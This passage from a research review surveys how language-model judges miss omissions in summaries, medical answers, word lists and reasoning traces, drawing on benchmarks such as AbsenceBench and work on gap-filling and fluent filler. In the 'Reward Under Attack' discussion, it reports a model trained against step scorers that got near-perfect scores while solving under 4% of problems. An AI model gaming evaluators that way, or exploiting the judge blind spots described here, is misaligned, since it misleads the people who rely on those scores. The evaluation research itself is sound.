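Summaries that people wrote in the past can also show which information is important. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) reports that omissions are now the most common failure in model-written summaries of patient records. Its detector is trained on summaries that clinicians wrote before language models were widely used. It predicts which sentences of the record a clinician would have included, then flags those that the new summary does not cover.

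### How well judges rate completeness

A completeness score is useful only if the evaluator can judge completeness. Few studies directly compare how well evaluators rate completeness and faithfulness, and the recent evidence is mixed.

Some evidence favours the judges. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026), judges rated summaries by people and by models on several qualities. Like human raters, every judge preferred the human summaries on both informativeness and faithfulness. Judges can therefore detect that one group of summaries contains less useful information than another. This is easier than noticing that a particular fact is missing, because even a slight tendency to rate more informative summaries higher becomes clear over many summaries.

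Dejl and colleagues gave a model a question, the background texts and an answer, and asked it to list the facts that the answer covered and the ones it missed. In a manual check of 50 cases, both lists were fully correct 88% of the time. Two more elaborate methods, one comparing individual facts and the other comparing answers to generated questions, were fully correct 48% and 66% of the time. Omissions were probably easier to spot in this dataset because the background texts contradicted each other and an incomplete answer typically gave only one side. On a second dataset with longer texts, the simple method sometimes failed to recognise the same fact in different words.

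Scores from different methods are also hard to compare. Dejl and colleagues applied their two best methods to the same answers by OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and got completeness scores of 0.71 and 0.83. They think the lower score came from dividing the background texts more finely into facts.

Results are much worse for small models looking for one missing detail. In *COVERAGE-TRACE*, Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) made 80 pairs of summaries from meeting transcripts. One summary in each pair contained a particular fact, such as a quantity or the reason for a decision, and the other left it out. Eight existing methods, some in simplified local versions, had AUCs between 0.50 and 0.64, where 0.5 is chance. A 14-billion-parameter judge that looked for omissions eight times per summary reached 0.55. The best result came from a small model that received the fact and only had to decide whether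 the summary implied it.

To test whether a summary includes a fact, Karkehabadi and colleagues propose changing the fact in the source instead of searching the summary for it. They might turn "three quarters" of schools into "two thirds", then measure how much the unchanged summary's probability drops under a language model. The drop should be larger if the summary states the original fact. Averaging over up to three replacements gave AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83. However, part of the signal came from wording. With a single replacement, the AUC was 0.71 to 0.78, and it fell to between 0.59 and 0.62 after they subtracted the effect of rephrasing the fact without changing its meaning. Someone must also choose which fact to test.

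Comparisons between judges and human raters are harder to interpret when the raters disagree with each other. *Play Favorites* (2025) compared the two on several qualities, including completeness and faithfulness, and found that judges matched the human raters more closely on the qualities where the raters agreed more with each other. A low correlation on completeness may therefore partly reflect an unclear standard for what counts as complete.

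### Complete and incomplete medical answers

In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested judges on answers to patients' medical questions, where an omission can do harm. The judges were Llama 3.3-70B, the medically trained OpenBioLLM-70B and OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini. Each model rated completeness on a three-point scale, on a five-point scale based on potential harm, and with a checklist of criteria specific to the question. For the two scales, the researchers also tried longer prompts with worked examples.

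The answers came from two datasets. MedExpert has 540 answers to clinician-written questions about prenatal care and young adults' mental health. Clinicians listed what each answer omitted and how harmful the omission could be. DeLucia and colleagues counted an answer as incomplete if it had an omission of at least moderate severity, and 34% did. They also took 1,281 questions, with model answers and clinician-written criteria, from HealthBench, a larger collection of health conversations. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 checked these answers against the criteria, and the 77% that met fewer than three-quarters of them counted as incomplete. The exact labels are somewhat uncertain because an appendix gives stricter definitions, under which a complete answer has no omissions or meets every criterion.

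The table shows the range of AUCs across the three models.

| Rating method | MedExpert | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Three-point scale | 0.50–0.55 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Three-point scale, with examples | 0.52–0.56 | 0.54–0.63 |
| Five-point scale | 0.50–0.56 | 0.53–0.66 |
| Five-point scale, with examples | 0.49–0.55 | 0.59–0.64 |
| Checklist | 0.50–0.51 | 0.85–0.93 |

The judges performed at or slightly above chance in every cell except the last. Clinicians who relied on the judges' scores would have to review 90% to 92% of all the answers to catch 90% of the incomplete ones, about as many as if they chose answers at random.

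The high checklist figures on HealthBench are inflated because GPT-4.1 produced the "correct" labels by checking the same answers against the same criteria that the judges then received. The figures mostly show that two models tend to agree when they apply the same list, and DeLucia and colleagues exclude them from their conclusions. MedExpert had no ready-made criteria, so each judge first had to write its own checklist, and the method did no better than chance.

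Adding examples made the judges flag many more answers as incomplete. With the three-point scale on HealthBench, Llama's detection rate for incomplete answers rose from 4% to 47%. DeLucia and colleagues attribute such gains to a lower threshold for calling an answer incomplete, rather than to better discrimination. GPT-5 Mini's results on the same test fit this explanation, since its detection rate rose while its AUC fell from 0.64 to 0.58. Llama's results fit less well, since its AUC also rose, from 0.53 to 0.63.

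Even when a judge correctly called an answer incomplete, it often did so for the wrong reasons. In one case, both the clinician and the judge rated a chatbot's answer about lifting weights during pregnancy as incomplete. The clinician said it lacked a warning about weights that could fall on the abdomen, while the judge's explanation listed missing advice on when to stop exercising and which conditions make it unsafe. When both rated an answer incomplete, their reasons matched fully in 24.6% of cases, overlapped partly in 45.2% and had nothing in common in 30.2%. These percentages are approximate because GPT-5 Mini, one of the judges, compared the reasons.

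The same classification covered disagreements between judges and clinicians. When judges wrongly flagged an answer, it was usually because of a gap that the clinician considered inessential. When they passed an answer that clinicians had found incomplete, they most often showed no awareness of the clinician's concern in their explanations (49% to 77% of cases, depending on the rating method).

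## Why finding an omission requires a list of what should be there

A judge that never thinks of a clinician's concern cannot check whether an answer addresses it. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* generalizes this point. A reviewer that can test any item it thinks of can find every wrong entry on a list, but it can't be sure the list is complete, because it has to think of a missing item before testing it.

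### The argument on a short list

Suppose a reviewer is given {2, 3, 5} as the list of primes below 12, which omits 7 and 11. The reviewer doesn't know which numbers are prime, but can ask whether any number is prime and get a correct answer. If the list had included 9, asking about 9 would have exposed the error. Asking about 2, 3 and 5 gets a yes each time, and nothing on the list would lead the reviewer to ask about 7 or 11.

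The reviewer can also ask about the eight numbers between 1 and 11 that are not on the list. Suppose it has seven questions and uses three on the listed numbers and four on 1, 4, 7 and 9. It discovers that 7 is missing but still knows nothing about 6, 8, 10 and 11. It would have received the same answers if the correct list had been {2, 3, 5, 7}, so it can't tell whether adding 7 has completed the list.

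The paper states the general version as its Observation 2. Let *C* be the correct set and *L* the list under review. The reviewer can ask whether any candidate it names belongs to *C*, and the answer is always right. It has fewer questions than there are candidates outside *L*, and it does not know how many members *C* has or which categories they must cover. Then:

- One question is enough to expose any wrong inclusion, since the item is already on the list.
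- At least two possible correct sets agree on everything the reviewer asked about but differ on some candidate it never named. The reviewer gets the same answers in both cases, so it cannot certify that *L* is complete.

The observation depends on each assumption. With eleven questions, the reviewer could test every number from 1 to 11 and determine whether the list is complete. If it knew that there were five primes, it would see that {2, 3, 5} is two short, although it would still have to find the missing ones. A reader who knows what a prime is can use the definition to work out that 11 belongs without asking, so the observation applies only to a reviewer who has to ask about each candidate.

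A reviewer can still guess well, as the one in the example did in finding 7, but guessing can't show that no further guess would succeed.

Review that only removes errors therefore does not fix omissions. If the list is {2, 3, 5, 9}, striking out the 9 raises precision from 3/4 to 1 but leaves recall at 3/5. Further rounds won't raise recall, however good the reviewer is at judging what is on the page.

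### Judging members and listing them

The argument assumes that naming candidates is harder than judging them. To measure the difference, *Judging Is Not Enumerating* gave models 240 lists of 15 English words, each with a simple rule such as "contains a double letter" or "ends in s". In one condition, the models judged each word separately. In another, they listed all the words that satisfied the rule. In a third, they wrote the rule as a short Python function, which was then run on the words. The models answered without reasoning first. All scores are F1.

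| Model | Lists the matching words | Judges each word | Writes the rule as code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.259 | 0.599 | 0.999 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.405 | 0.657 | 0.978 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.475 | 0.761 | 0.999 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.483 | 0.769 | not tested |

Every model was better at judging than at listing. The gap was 0.34 for the smallest model and between 0.25 and 0.29 for the others, so larger models did not eliminate it. Yet the models wrote the rule almost perfectly, so they had understood the task.

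This gap is a different problem from the one in Observation 2. The models had trouble producing the right subset in one pass, even though all 15 words were in the prompt and they did not have to think of any candidates. When the 72-billion-parameter model had to write yes or no beside every word in a single reply, its score rose to 0.714, almost the same as the 0.718 it got in that comparison from judging the words one at a time. The 7-billion-parameter model gained much less, going from 0.405 to 0.471.

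Low listing scores do not always mean omissions. A version of Qwen2.5-7B without instruction training listed 8.5 words on average when only 4.9 were correct, so its low score came from listing too many wrong words rather than from stopping early.

Reasoning before answering nearly removed the gap between listing and judging on these word lists. Without reasoning, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 scored 0.673 at listing and 0.932 at judging. With reasoning, it scored 0.976 and 0.984. Claude Opus 4.8 improved from 0.881 to 0.964 at listing, still 0.035 below its judging score. A model that reasons can apply the rule to each word in turn before it writes the list, much as the Python function does.

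Both of these solutions depend on having a rule. The prompt told the models that the words should contain a double letter, so they did not have to discover this. The results were less consistent when models had to write tests for a program from a description of what it should do. A set of tests defines which programs count as correct, so it serves as a list even though it names no programs. The Qwen models' tests accepted only 19% to 42% of correct programs, mostly because the models got expected outputs wrong or invented requirements. With reasoning on, the F1 of Opus 4.8's tests rose from 0.650 to 0.864, still below the 0.960 it scored when judging programs directly. GPT-5.1's tests did not improve.

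The researchers tried to improve the lists by having models list candidates ten times per item and then filter the results, but the final lists were no better overall than a single attempt. The combined lists still contained at most 55% of the correct members, and filtering cannot add a member that none of the attempts named. The models also filtered poorly because they were bad at judging their own doubtful suggestions.

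### Reviewing lists with planted errors

The paper also tested review itself, using synonyms. Each item had a meaning, an example sentence and an answer key of three to eight words from WordNet, a lexical database. The reviewer saw one of three versions of the key: complete, with two wrong words added, or with two valid words removed. The reviewer could add or remove any words.

| Reviewer | Planted wrong words removed | Missing words restored | Words removed per complete key | Words added per complete key |
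|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.6% | 10.0% | 2.06 | 1.10 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 86.0% | 14.8% | 1.83 | 1.18 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 86.0% | 37.5% | 1.09 | 5.46 |

The two smaller models found planted wrong words about six to seven times as often as missing ones. For the largest model, which padded even complete keys, the ratio was only 2.3.

The ratio of six or seven probably overstates the difference. The smaller models also struck out about two valid words from every complete key, which is a lot for keys of this length, so they would have removed some of the planted words just as indiscriminately.

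A second experiment, with GPT-5.1 as the reviewer, accounted for false alarms. It used both the synonyms and the word lists with mechanical rules. For the word lists, the reviewer could see all 15 candidates.

| Material and fault | Planted fault corrected | Complete keys given the same kind of edit | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word lists, wrong word added | 94.3% | 64.0% | +30 points |
| Word lists, valid word removed | 63.6% | 54.4% | +9 points |
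| Synonyms, wrong word added | 85.8% | 65.4% | +20 points |
| Synonyms, valid word removed | 56.9% | 84.2% | −27 points |

The 9-point difference for missing words on the word lists is too small to distinguish from zero. The negative figure for synonyms doesn't show that the reviewer did worse than chance, because the scoring was biased against it. The reviewer got credit for restoring a missing word only if it named that exact word, but any addition to a complete key counted as a false alarm. Some of those additions may have been right, since WordNet lacks some genuine synonyms. The word lists are better evidence because their rules specify exactly which words belong.

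They are also the more surprising result. Observation 2 does not explain them, since a reviewer given 15 words could check them all. GPT-5.1 had everything it needed to find the missing words, but it still worsened nearly as many complete keys as it repaired damaged ones.

The researchers report a similar pattern in a real system that wrote school test questions. Among the answer-key errors, 316 were omissions and 33 were wrong inclusions. As a model reviewed each key over several rounds, wrong inclusions fell and omissions rose. Removing only wrong entries would not have added omissions, so the rise suggests that the reviewer also deleted valid ones. This evidence is weak because an automatic grader sorted the errors, and when it graded the same fill-in questions again, it repeated only 25% of its fail verdicts.

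In these tests, the researchers did not tell reviewers how many entries a key should have or give them a list of categories to cover. Doing either would relax an assumption of Observation 2, and the researchers accept that giving reviewers more information could shrink the asymmetry.

### Finding missing lines with the original in view

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can find omissions when they are shown the complete text. If not knowing what should be there were the only difficulty, this should solve it. The models were given an original document and a copy with about 10% of its lines removed, and asked for the missing lines. For example, a model might see 117, 121, 125, 129 and then 117, 125, 129, and the correct reply would be 121.

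The benchmark has 4,302 items of three kinds: poems, number sequences and GitHub pull requests (proposed changes to a program's code). The two versions of an item together average about 5,000 tokens, or word pieces. Scores are again F1, here out of 100, so a model cannot do well by copying out the whole original.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning turned on had the highest overall score of the 14 models, at 71.2. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 69.6 with reasoning, and GPT-4o scored 42.0. Code was the hardest material, with no model scoring above 40.0. Reasoning raised Gemini's average by 7.6 points and Claude's by 2.7. When reasoning, the models wrote about 8,000 extra tokens, more than the length of the two documents they were comparing.

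Fu and colleagues then tested three of the models on finding added lines. They inserted lines from *Harry Potter* into poems and code at the same rate as the earlier deletions. All three models scored about 99.5 on the poems and at least 86.2 on the code. For deleted lines, the same models had scored between 30 and 74 on poems and between 29 and 36 on code.

Part of that difference comes from what was inserted. A sentence from *Harry Potter* stands out in a block of code even to a reader who has never seen the original. To detect a plausible extra line of verse or code, the models would have had to compare the two versions, as they did for the deletions.

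Models also did worse when fewer lines were missing. Fu and colleagues suggest that a model can copy out a long missing passage more easily than jump between isolated lines. The scoring probably contributes too. Suppose a model finds 80% of the missing lines and wrongly reports five others. Its F1 is 70 if ten lines are missing and 84 if fifty are, because five wrong reports lower precision more when there are fewer correct ones.

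AbsenceBench's website, *Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing*, covers only the original 14 models, so its top score of 71.2 doesn't show how later models perform. *Croissant Tasks* (2026), a project on making evaluations easier to repeat, had AI agents write software to rerun the benchmark, once from the original paper and once from a structured summary of it.

| | Poems | Number sequences | Code changes |
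|---|---|---|---|
| Best original score for each type | 87.3 | 96.0 | 40.0 |
| Rerun from the paper | 98.6 | 100.0 | 44.7 |
| Rerun from the summary | 98.6 | 100.0 | 23.4 |

The poems and number sequences are essentially solved. Code scores are still low, but now because the model reports many lines that aren't missing. The rerun with the original prompt, which told the model to consider only changed lines, recovered 99.9% of the missing code lines but reported 13 lines per item on average, when fewer than four were missing. The rerun with a general prompt recovered 92.6% and reported 26 lines per item.

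The way the software ran the test also affected the scores. The first attempts scored 71.3 and 58.6 overall. Running the items in smaller batches, with checks on the number and order of the replies, raised the scores to 96.1 and 91.6. Some apparent failures to notice omissions may therefore be errors in how the software ran a long test.

Fu and colleagues point out that a simple program could find every missing line by comparing the two versions. A model that can write and run such a program should find the task easy, but its score would then be a poor measure of how well it reads. The agents in *Croissant Tasks* wrote software to administer the test, which is different from letting the tested model use code to compare the documents.

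Success on this benchmark would not show that models can find omissions in general. A judge of a clinical note or a reasoning trace usually has no complete original to compare it with, and the missing item may be a fact rather than a specific line. Fox and colleagues describe their work on clinical notes as this harder case.

### The attention hypothesis

Fu and colleagues suggest that the models' trouble with deleted lines comes from attention, the mechanism by which a transformer, the usual design for language models, combines information from different parts of a text. It works in four steps:

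1. For the token it is processing, the model computes a vector called a query. For every token it can draw on, it computes a key and a value.
2. It compares the query with each key to get a score, *s*.
3. It turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. The weight on token *i* is exp(*sᵢ*) divided by the sum of exp(*s*) over all the available tokens.
4. It adds up the values, each multiplied by its weight.

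Suppose the text is 117, 121, 125, 129, and a query gives 121 a score of 3 and the others 0. Since exp(3) is about 20 and exp(0) is 1, the attention weight on 121 is 20/23, or 0.87, and each of the others gets about 0.04. If someone deletes 121, there is no key for the gap and the weights must still add up to 1, so the three remaining tokens get a third each.

To test the idea, Fu and colleagues put a marker reading "missing line" wherever they had deleted something. The marker's tokens have their own keys, so the model can attend to them. Average scores rose from 66.9 to 83.3 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from 35.5 to 52.1 for GPT-4.1 mini, and from 40.2 to 62.1 for Llama 4 Maverick.

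These gains are large, but other explanations fit them equally well. The markers also show how many lines are missing and where, so the model only has to find the line before each marker in the original and copy the one after it. Any reader would find that easier, with or without attention. A row of ten underscores raised GPT-4.1 mini to 46.5, while the words "missing line" raised it to 52.1, so the marker's meaning seems to matter as well as its presence. Fu and colleagues did not test markers in the wrong places or give the model only the number of missing lines, either of which would help separate these explanations.

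The hypothesis that a deleted line leaves attention with nothing to attend to also fits the benchmark awkwardly. The line has no key in the copy, but it still has one in the original, which is in the same prompt. A model can look for each line of the original in the copy. The hard part is noticing when there is no match, and doing so across hundreds of lines. This may well be difficult for attention, but that is a narrower claim than the hypothesis makes.

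Scores also vary too much between types of material for attention alone to explain them. Without reasoning, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 91.4 on number sequences and 35.7 on code, using the same attention mechanism for both. Fu and colleagues call the attention explanation an initial hypothesis, although they describe the problem in their abstract as a fundamental limitation.

There is also direct evidence that attention can represent an absence. *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) studied GPT-2 small, an early and very small language model, by breaking down the output of its attention layers into features, which are patterns of activity that respond to particular kinds of text. One feature becomes active at "com" if "://" came earlier, so it appears to detect web addresses. But if "twitter" is also present, it draws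 attention away from "://" and suppresses the feature. The feature's activity therefore indicates a web address without "twitter" in it.

Friedman and colleagues call this an absence rule, and they found such rules for more than a quarter of the features in the first layer. To test the effect directly, they inserted distracting words like "twitter" into texts that activated a feature. The feature's activity fell, and it fell further as they added more copies. These rules are possible because words share attention, which Fu and colleagues blame for the difficulty. A word that is present takes attention from the others, so its absence leaves a measurable difference.

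This rules out the strongest version of the hypothesis, that attention cannot encode absence at all, but it does not show that a model can find an arbitrary missing line or reasoning step. The feature registers the absence of "twitter" only because training gave that word a role in suppressing the feature, so the network in effect has a built-in list of what should be there, with "twitter" as its only entry.

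### Which limits apply to a reasoning trace

The limit in Observation 2 applies to people as well as models, and a better model cannot remove it. A reviewer who knows more can name more things that might be missing, but still cannot confirm that the list is complete without a count, a rule or some other test of coverage. By contrast, failures that occur when the reviewer can see every candidate or the whole original are not logically inevitable, and reasoning, code and newer models have already reduced them.

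A reasoning trace falls somewhere between these cases because its steps depend on each other. In the ticket trace without step 3, the number 108 appears with no derivation. A reviewer who checks how each step follows from the earlier ones can find that gap without first listing the required steps. This check is a partial test of coverage that isn't possible with an unordered list of primes.

That test fails when no later step visibly uses the missing one, as in the ticket trace that gave eight people the group discount. To find that fault, the reviewer has to remember that the discount has a condition. The question states the condition, so a reviewer who went through the question line by line would find it. The clinician's warning about lifting weights during pregnancy was in neither the question nor the answer, so a reviewer could only get it from its own knowledge or from someone else's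 list.

An evaluator with a list of what should be there can check for each item instead of having to work out what might be missing. This may be why GPT-4.1 scored the shortened traces in Mittal and Arike's experiment lower when it could also see the deleted steps. Fox and colleagues use the same principle when they check a clinical note against one listed fact at a time.

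## Why an incomplete trace that reads well gets full credit

Even without a list of required steps, a judge can find some gaps by checking whether each step follows from the earlier ones. Yet judges pass many traces that fail this check. Researchers have proposed four reasons. The judge may supply the missing step itself, mistake fluent wording for reasoning, stop looking for faults once it sees a correct answer, or answer a narrower question than the experimenter intended. Unlike the attention hypothesis, these reasons could explain why even a judge that can easily locate a deleted line passes an incomplete trace.

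The reasons a judge might give an incomplete trace full credit are hard to separate. A trace with one step deleted usually still reads well, ends in the right answer and has a gap that is easy to fill, so a judge might pass it for any of these reasons.

### Supplying the missing step

In gap-filling, an evaluator supplies a missing step from its own knowledge without mentioning it. If evaluators do this, they should accept a trace with a missing step more often when the step is easy to work out than when they cannot supply it.

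Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LogicGraph*, describe a likely case. Their benchmark has 900 logic problems, each with a set of facts and rules and a conclusion to prove. Rule 5 of one problem is

Operational and Dispensers → Controlled.

A proof by the model QwQ-32B took "Operational" from its first step and "Dispensers" from the problem's Fact 2, then concluded "Controlled" without citing Rule 5. The conclusion does not follow from those two premises, since both could be true of something that isn't controlled.

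In Wu and colleagues' method for checking proofs, a language model translates each step into logical notation, and a theorem-proving program called Prover9 tests whether the premises cited for the step entail its conclusion. Prover9 rejected this step, but language models that judged the proof directly accepted it. Wu and colleagues conclude that such judges favour plausibility over strict entailment and may fill in a missing rule from the context or prior knowledge.

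They describe such errors as frequent but do not count them. The closest figure they give is each method's agreement with human annotators on whether a whole proof was valid, which was 71% to 84% for three judges and about 95% for the formal method. The judges also made the opposite mistake, as when DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, in another step, rejected a valid inference that drew one conclusion from three premises at once.

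In the Rule 5 example, a judge could reasonably have asked whether the conclusion was right, while Prover9 tested whether the cited premises were enough to prove it. "Controlled" did follow from the full problem, which included Rule 5. A verdict of "valid" with no explanation also doesn't show whether the judge filled in the missing rule or never checked the step.

A judge's written reasoning can show why it gave an incomplete solution full marks. Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, had models grade 1,001 mathematics solutions that reached a correct answer through deliberately flawed reasoning. In one problem, Henry takes a 60-mile bike trip, stopping after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end. The solution computes 60 − 20 = 40, then gives 25 miles as the distance between the stops without showing the subtraction of 15. In its reasoning, DeepSeek-R1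 pointed out that the solution never mentions the 15 miles, concluded that the student must have used the figure "internally", and gave full marks.

The dataset has four kinds of flaw. The table shows how often three open models rejected each kind.

| Flaw | GPT-oss-20B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circular argument | 93.7% | 88.3% | 100.0% |
| Necessary fact deleted from the question | 68.2% | 63.0% | 73.2% |
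| Step deleted from the solution | 41.1% | 13.7% | 37.5% |
| Steps in random order | 22.8% | 17.2% | 50.0% |

Gap-filling would explain the difference between the second and third rows. A judge can rebuild a missing step from the question, but if the question itself lacks a fact, the judge cannot confirm what the solution assumes. The models rejected solutions to such questions 27 to 49 percentage points more often. However, these solutions also contain an unsupported premise, so part of the difference may arise because errors of commission are easier to spot than omissions.

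If judges fill gaps, a format that makes every premise explicit should help them. Saldivar and Slivinski (2026), in *Theoria*, rewrite a solution as a series of states, each listing what the argument has established so far. A judge then decides whether the stated justification fully accounts for each change from one state to the next. On 95 proofs with planted errors, judges using this format caught 90.6% of hidden premises, compared with 62.5% for judges that assessed each proof as a whole. The two methods did equally well on arithmetic errors and misapplied theorems.

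Saldivar and Slivinski had predicted this pattern, because readers can see a wrong number in ordinary prose but not a hidden premise. The hidden-premise result supports the gap-filling explanation. The equal scores on other kinds of error add little support, because the reported percentages imply that each method missed only two of about 43 such proofs, which left almost no room for improvement.

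### Mistaking fluent wording for reasoning

Mittal and Arike suggest that judges treat surface coherence as evidence that a trace is complete. If so, we would expect judges to give credit for sentences that sound like reasoning but contribute nothing to it.

*FluffInjector* (2026) tests this with pairs of traces. One trace in each pair is sound. In the other, filler such as "Let's slow down and check our negatives here" replaces 25% to 40% of the steps, while the number of steps and the final answer stay the same. GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct served as judges and often accepted the traces with filler. GPT-4.1's error rate was 37.43%, compared with 2.68% for SmartRM, a verifier trained with the benchmark.

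Because the number of steps is the same, a judge cannot spot the damaged trace by counting them. But the answer is still correct, and a reader can often work out the replaced calculation, so the errors could also be explained by judges filling in the gap themselves. Comparing these traces with copies that omit the same steps without adding filler would show how much the filler matters. SmartRM's low rate is also ambiguous, since its training may have taught it to recognise filler phrases rather than missing inferences.

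Work on trained step scorers gives mixed support. *Reward Under Attack* reports that rewording a correct solution barely changed its score, but the scorers often missed deliberately corrupted reasoning. A model trained to maximise these scores got nearly perfect marks but solved less than 4% of the problems correctly. The paper compares the scorers to "fluency detectors". *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* also concludes that such models mainly assess coherence, but found that truncated or incomplete steps changed their scores significantly. The models therefore do respond to some omissions, perhaps because those omissions disrupt a familiar pattern.

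The circular solutions that Sun and colleagues used are evidence against the strongest version of this explanation, that fluent wording is enough to pass a judge. These solutions are confident academic prose with almost no calculation. Judges should then have passed them more often than solutions with a deleted step, but the open models rejected at least 88% of them.

Some solutions still passed. One invoked a "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium" to assert that a collection of 60 cars and trucks, with twice as many cars as trucks, contained 20 trucks. OpenAI's GPT 6 Astra called the terminology unnecessary but gave full marks because it read the solution as equivalent to *t* + 2*t* = 60. The solution never states that equation, although it does mention that 20 trucks and twice as many cars make 60.

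Fluent filler may work best when most of the real argument is intact, as in *FluffInjector*, where at least 60% of the steps are kept. *QEDBENCH* (2026), though, found in a review of university-level proof grading that judges were reluctant to give any coherent mathematics a zero, even when it was irrelevant to the problem.

### Stopping at a correct answer

Sun and colleagues put more weight on the final answer. They argue that reasoning models, which developers train heavily to produce correct answers, tend to judge a trace by solving the problem themselves and checking that the answers match. Such a judge should do well when the reasoning and the answer are both right or both wrong, and badly when flawed reasoning leads to a right answer.

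Nine models graded solutions from 0 to 3, and all of them missed flaws more often when the final answer was right. Each gave full marks to at least 90.5% of the sound solutions and marked down at least 97.4% of the flawed ones with wrong answers. When flawed solutions had right answers, OpenAI's o1 marked down only 25.2% and GPT 5 marked down 51.6%. Newer models did better, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was the best at 83.4%, but all nine did poorly on missing steps.

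This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the answer, because the two sets of flawed solutions contained different kinds of error. A model had written the wrong-answer solutions to include faults such as miscalculations, which may be easier to spot than deleted or shuffled steps. Sun and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment that kept the reasoning fixed. They took flawed solutions that an open model had wrongly passed and used a technique called activation patching:

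1. They made a copy of each solution with its final answer raised by one.
2. They ran the model on the copy and saved its activations, the numbers it computes internally, at the position of the answer.
3. They ran the model on the original solution but substituted the saved activations at that position.
4. They recorded whether the verdict changed from "correct" to "incorrect".

They replaced the activations in every layer or in a single layer. For comparison, they also changed the answer in the text. The table shows how often the verdict changed.

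| Model | Answer changed in the text | All layers patched | One layer patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-20B | 69.8% | 55.6% | 14.2% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 80.5% | 80.5% | 47.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 50.5% | 52.2% | 27.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 87.3% | 85.6% | 44.1% |

A breakdown by flaw for the three larger models gives rates of 46% to 61% for solutions with a deleted step.

The answer clearly affects the verdict. It is less clear that a right answer makes judges overlook a gap, because raising the answer by one introduces a new error, and a judge that then rejects the solution may be reacting only to that error. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-oss-20B first passed a circular simplification of an algebraic expression. After the patch changed a coefficient from 21 to 22, it rejected the solution because of that coefficient. Patching sound solutions in the same way would be a useful control. If those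 verdicts changed just as often, the changed verdicts on flawed solutions would not be evidence that the judge had detected the original flaws.

Sun and colleagues also trained a probe, a simple classifier that uses a model's activations to estimate whether the reasoning the model is grading is valid. For flawed solutions that GPT-oss-20B later passed, the probe's estimate started near 0.5 and rose above 0.8 just before the verdict. They interpret this as the correct answer gradually overriding the model's representation of the flaw.

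But this probe was trained only on solutions that the model had graded accurately, so the model's verdict always matched the solution's validity in the training data. The probe may therefore have learned to predict the verdict rather than the validity of the reasoning, which would also explain why it was wrong about the solutions that the model misjudged.

### Answering a narrower question

A judge may also omit a gap from its verdict because the question seems to be about something else. If so, changing only the instruction should change what the judge reports.

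Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, tested this with 64 written radiology scenarios. Each described a lung nodule and an unrelated critical finding, such as a tension pneumothorax (a collapsed lung that can quickly become fatal). When asked for all clinically significant findings, four models mentioned the critical one almost every time. When asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, GPT-4o mentioned it in 8% of cases, GPT-4o mini in 9%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 48% and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 53%. When told to report only the nodule, none mentioned it.

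More capable models did not always do better. In a test on 24 of the scenarios, GPT-5 left out the critical finding in every valid response to the narrower instructions, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so at least 91% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 reported it in at least 83% of cases, even when the instruction excluded everything but the nodule.

Response length also seemed to matter. When asked one narrow question about the nodule, the models wrote 189 characters on average and almost never mentioned the critical finding. When asked three such questions, they wrote longer responses, and Haiku mentioned the finding 88% of the time, although the OpenAI models still never did.

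An obvious objection is that the models were following instructions. Shin replies that instructions also cause inattentional blindness in people, as when observers counting basketball passes fail to notice someone in a gorilla suit. This supports the comparison with people, but the models may still have registered the finding and left it out because the request seemed to exclude it. The request for a detailed work-up is the more informative test because it contained no instruction to ignore anything.

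These models were reporting findings that were present in the text, so the results apply to judges of incomplete traces only by analogy. Studies of judges give more direct evidence. Madiraju asked judges only whether the answer followed, and they passed most solutions with a deleted step. In Park and colleagues' experiment, judges detected omissions more than twice as often, without more false alarms, when the prompt described the types of error. Much of the failure in that experiment therefore came from the wording of the prompt.

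A clearer question does not always solve the problem. Mittal and Arike asked directly how much of the reasoning was present and still got generous scores. Sun and colleagues' grading instructions listed "logical leaps" as grounds for a low mark, but none of the six worked examples lost marks for a missing step. In a stricter prompt, they told four open models to reject any solution with a logical gap, even if its answer was right. All four still had much more trouble judging flawed solutions than sound ones.

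### When passing a gap is reasonable

Some of this leniency is appropriate. For *Acceptable gaps in mathematical proofs*, Andersen (2020) interviewed mathematicians about how they referee papers and found that they limit only certain kinds of intentional gap. An evaluator that flagged every gap would flag nearly every published proof, so its flags would be useless for deciding which proofs to trust.

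Automated graders can be too strict. *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026) reports that a model marked students down for skipping steps that the course allowed them to omit. On one later part of a problem, graduate and undergraduate assistants agreed with each other about 93% of the time, but each group agreed with the model only 33% of the time. The model also tended to penalise real mistakes more heavily, so skipped steps explain only part of the disagreement.

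*Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) found that an evaluator without added context gave weak proofs, which deserved 0 to 2 points, an average of 1.7 points too many. The paper's grader sometimes made the opposite error, treating a long stretch of a proof as unproven because of one trivial omission.

One way to avoid both errors is to separate finding a possible fault from deciding whether it matters. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) have one component propose errors and another classify each as unreal, minor or substantial. Only a substantial error leads to rejection. With gpt-oss-120b on research-level mathematics, judging one proposed error at a time gave an AUC of 0.90, compared with 0.68 for judging whole solutions. These figures are not strictly comparable, because the first is measured over errors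 and the second over solutions. Nie and colleagues also point out that the line between minor and substantial depends on the use, since a flaw acceptable in a proof sketch could cause a serious accident in a production system.

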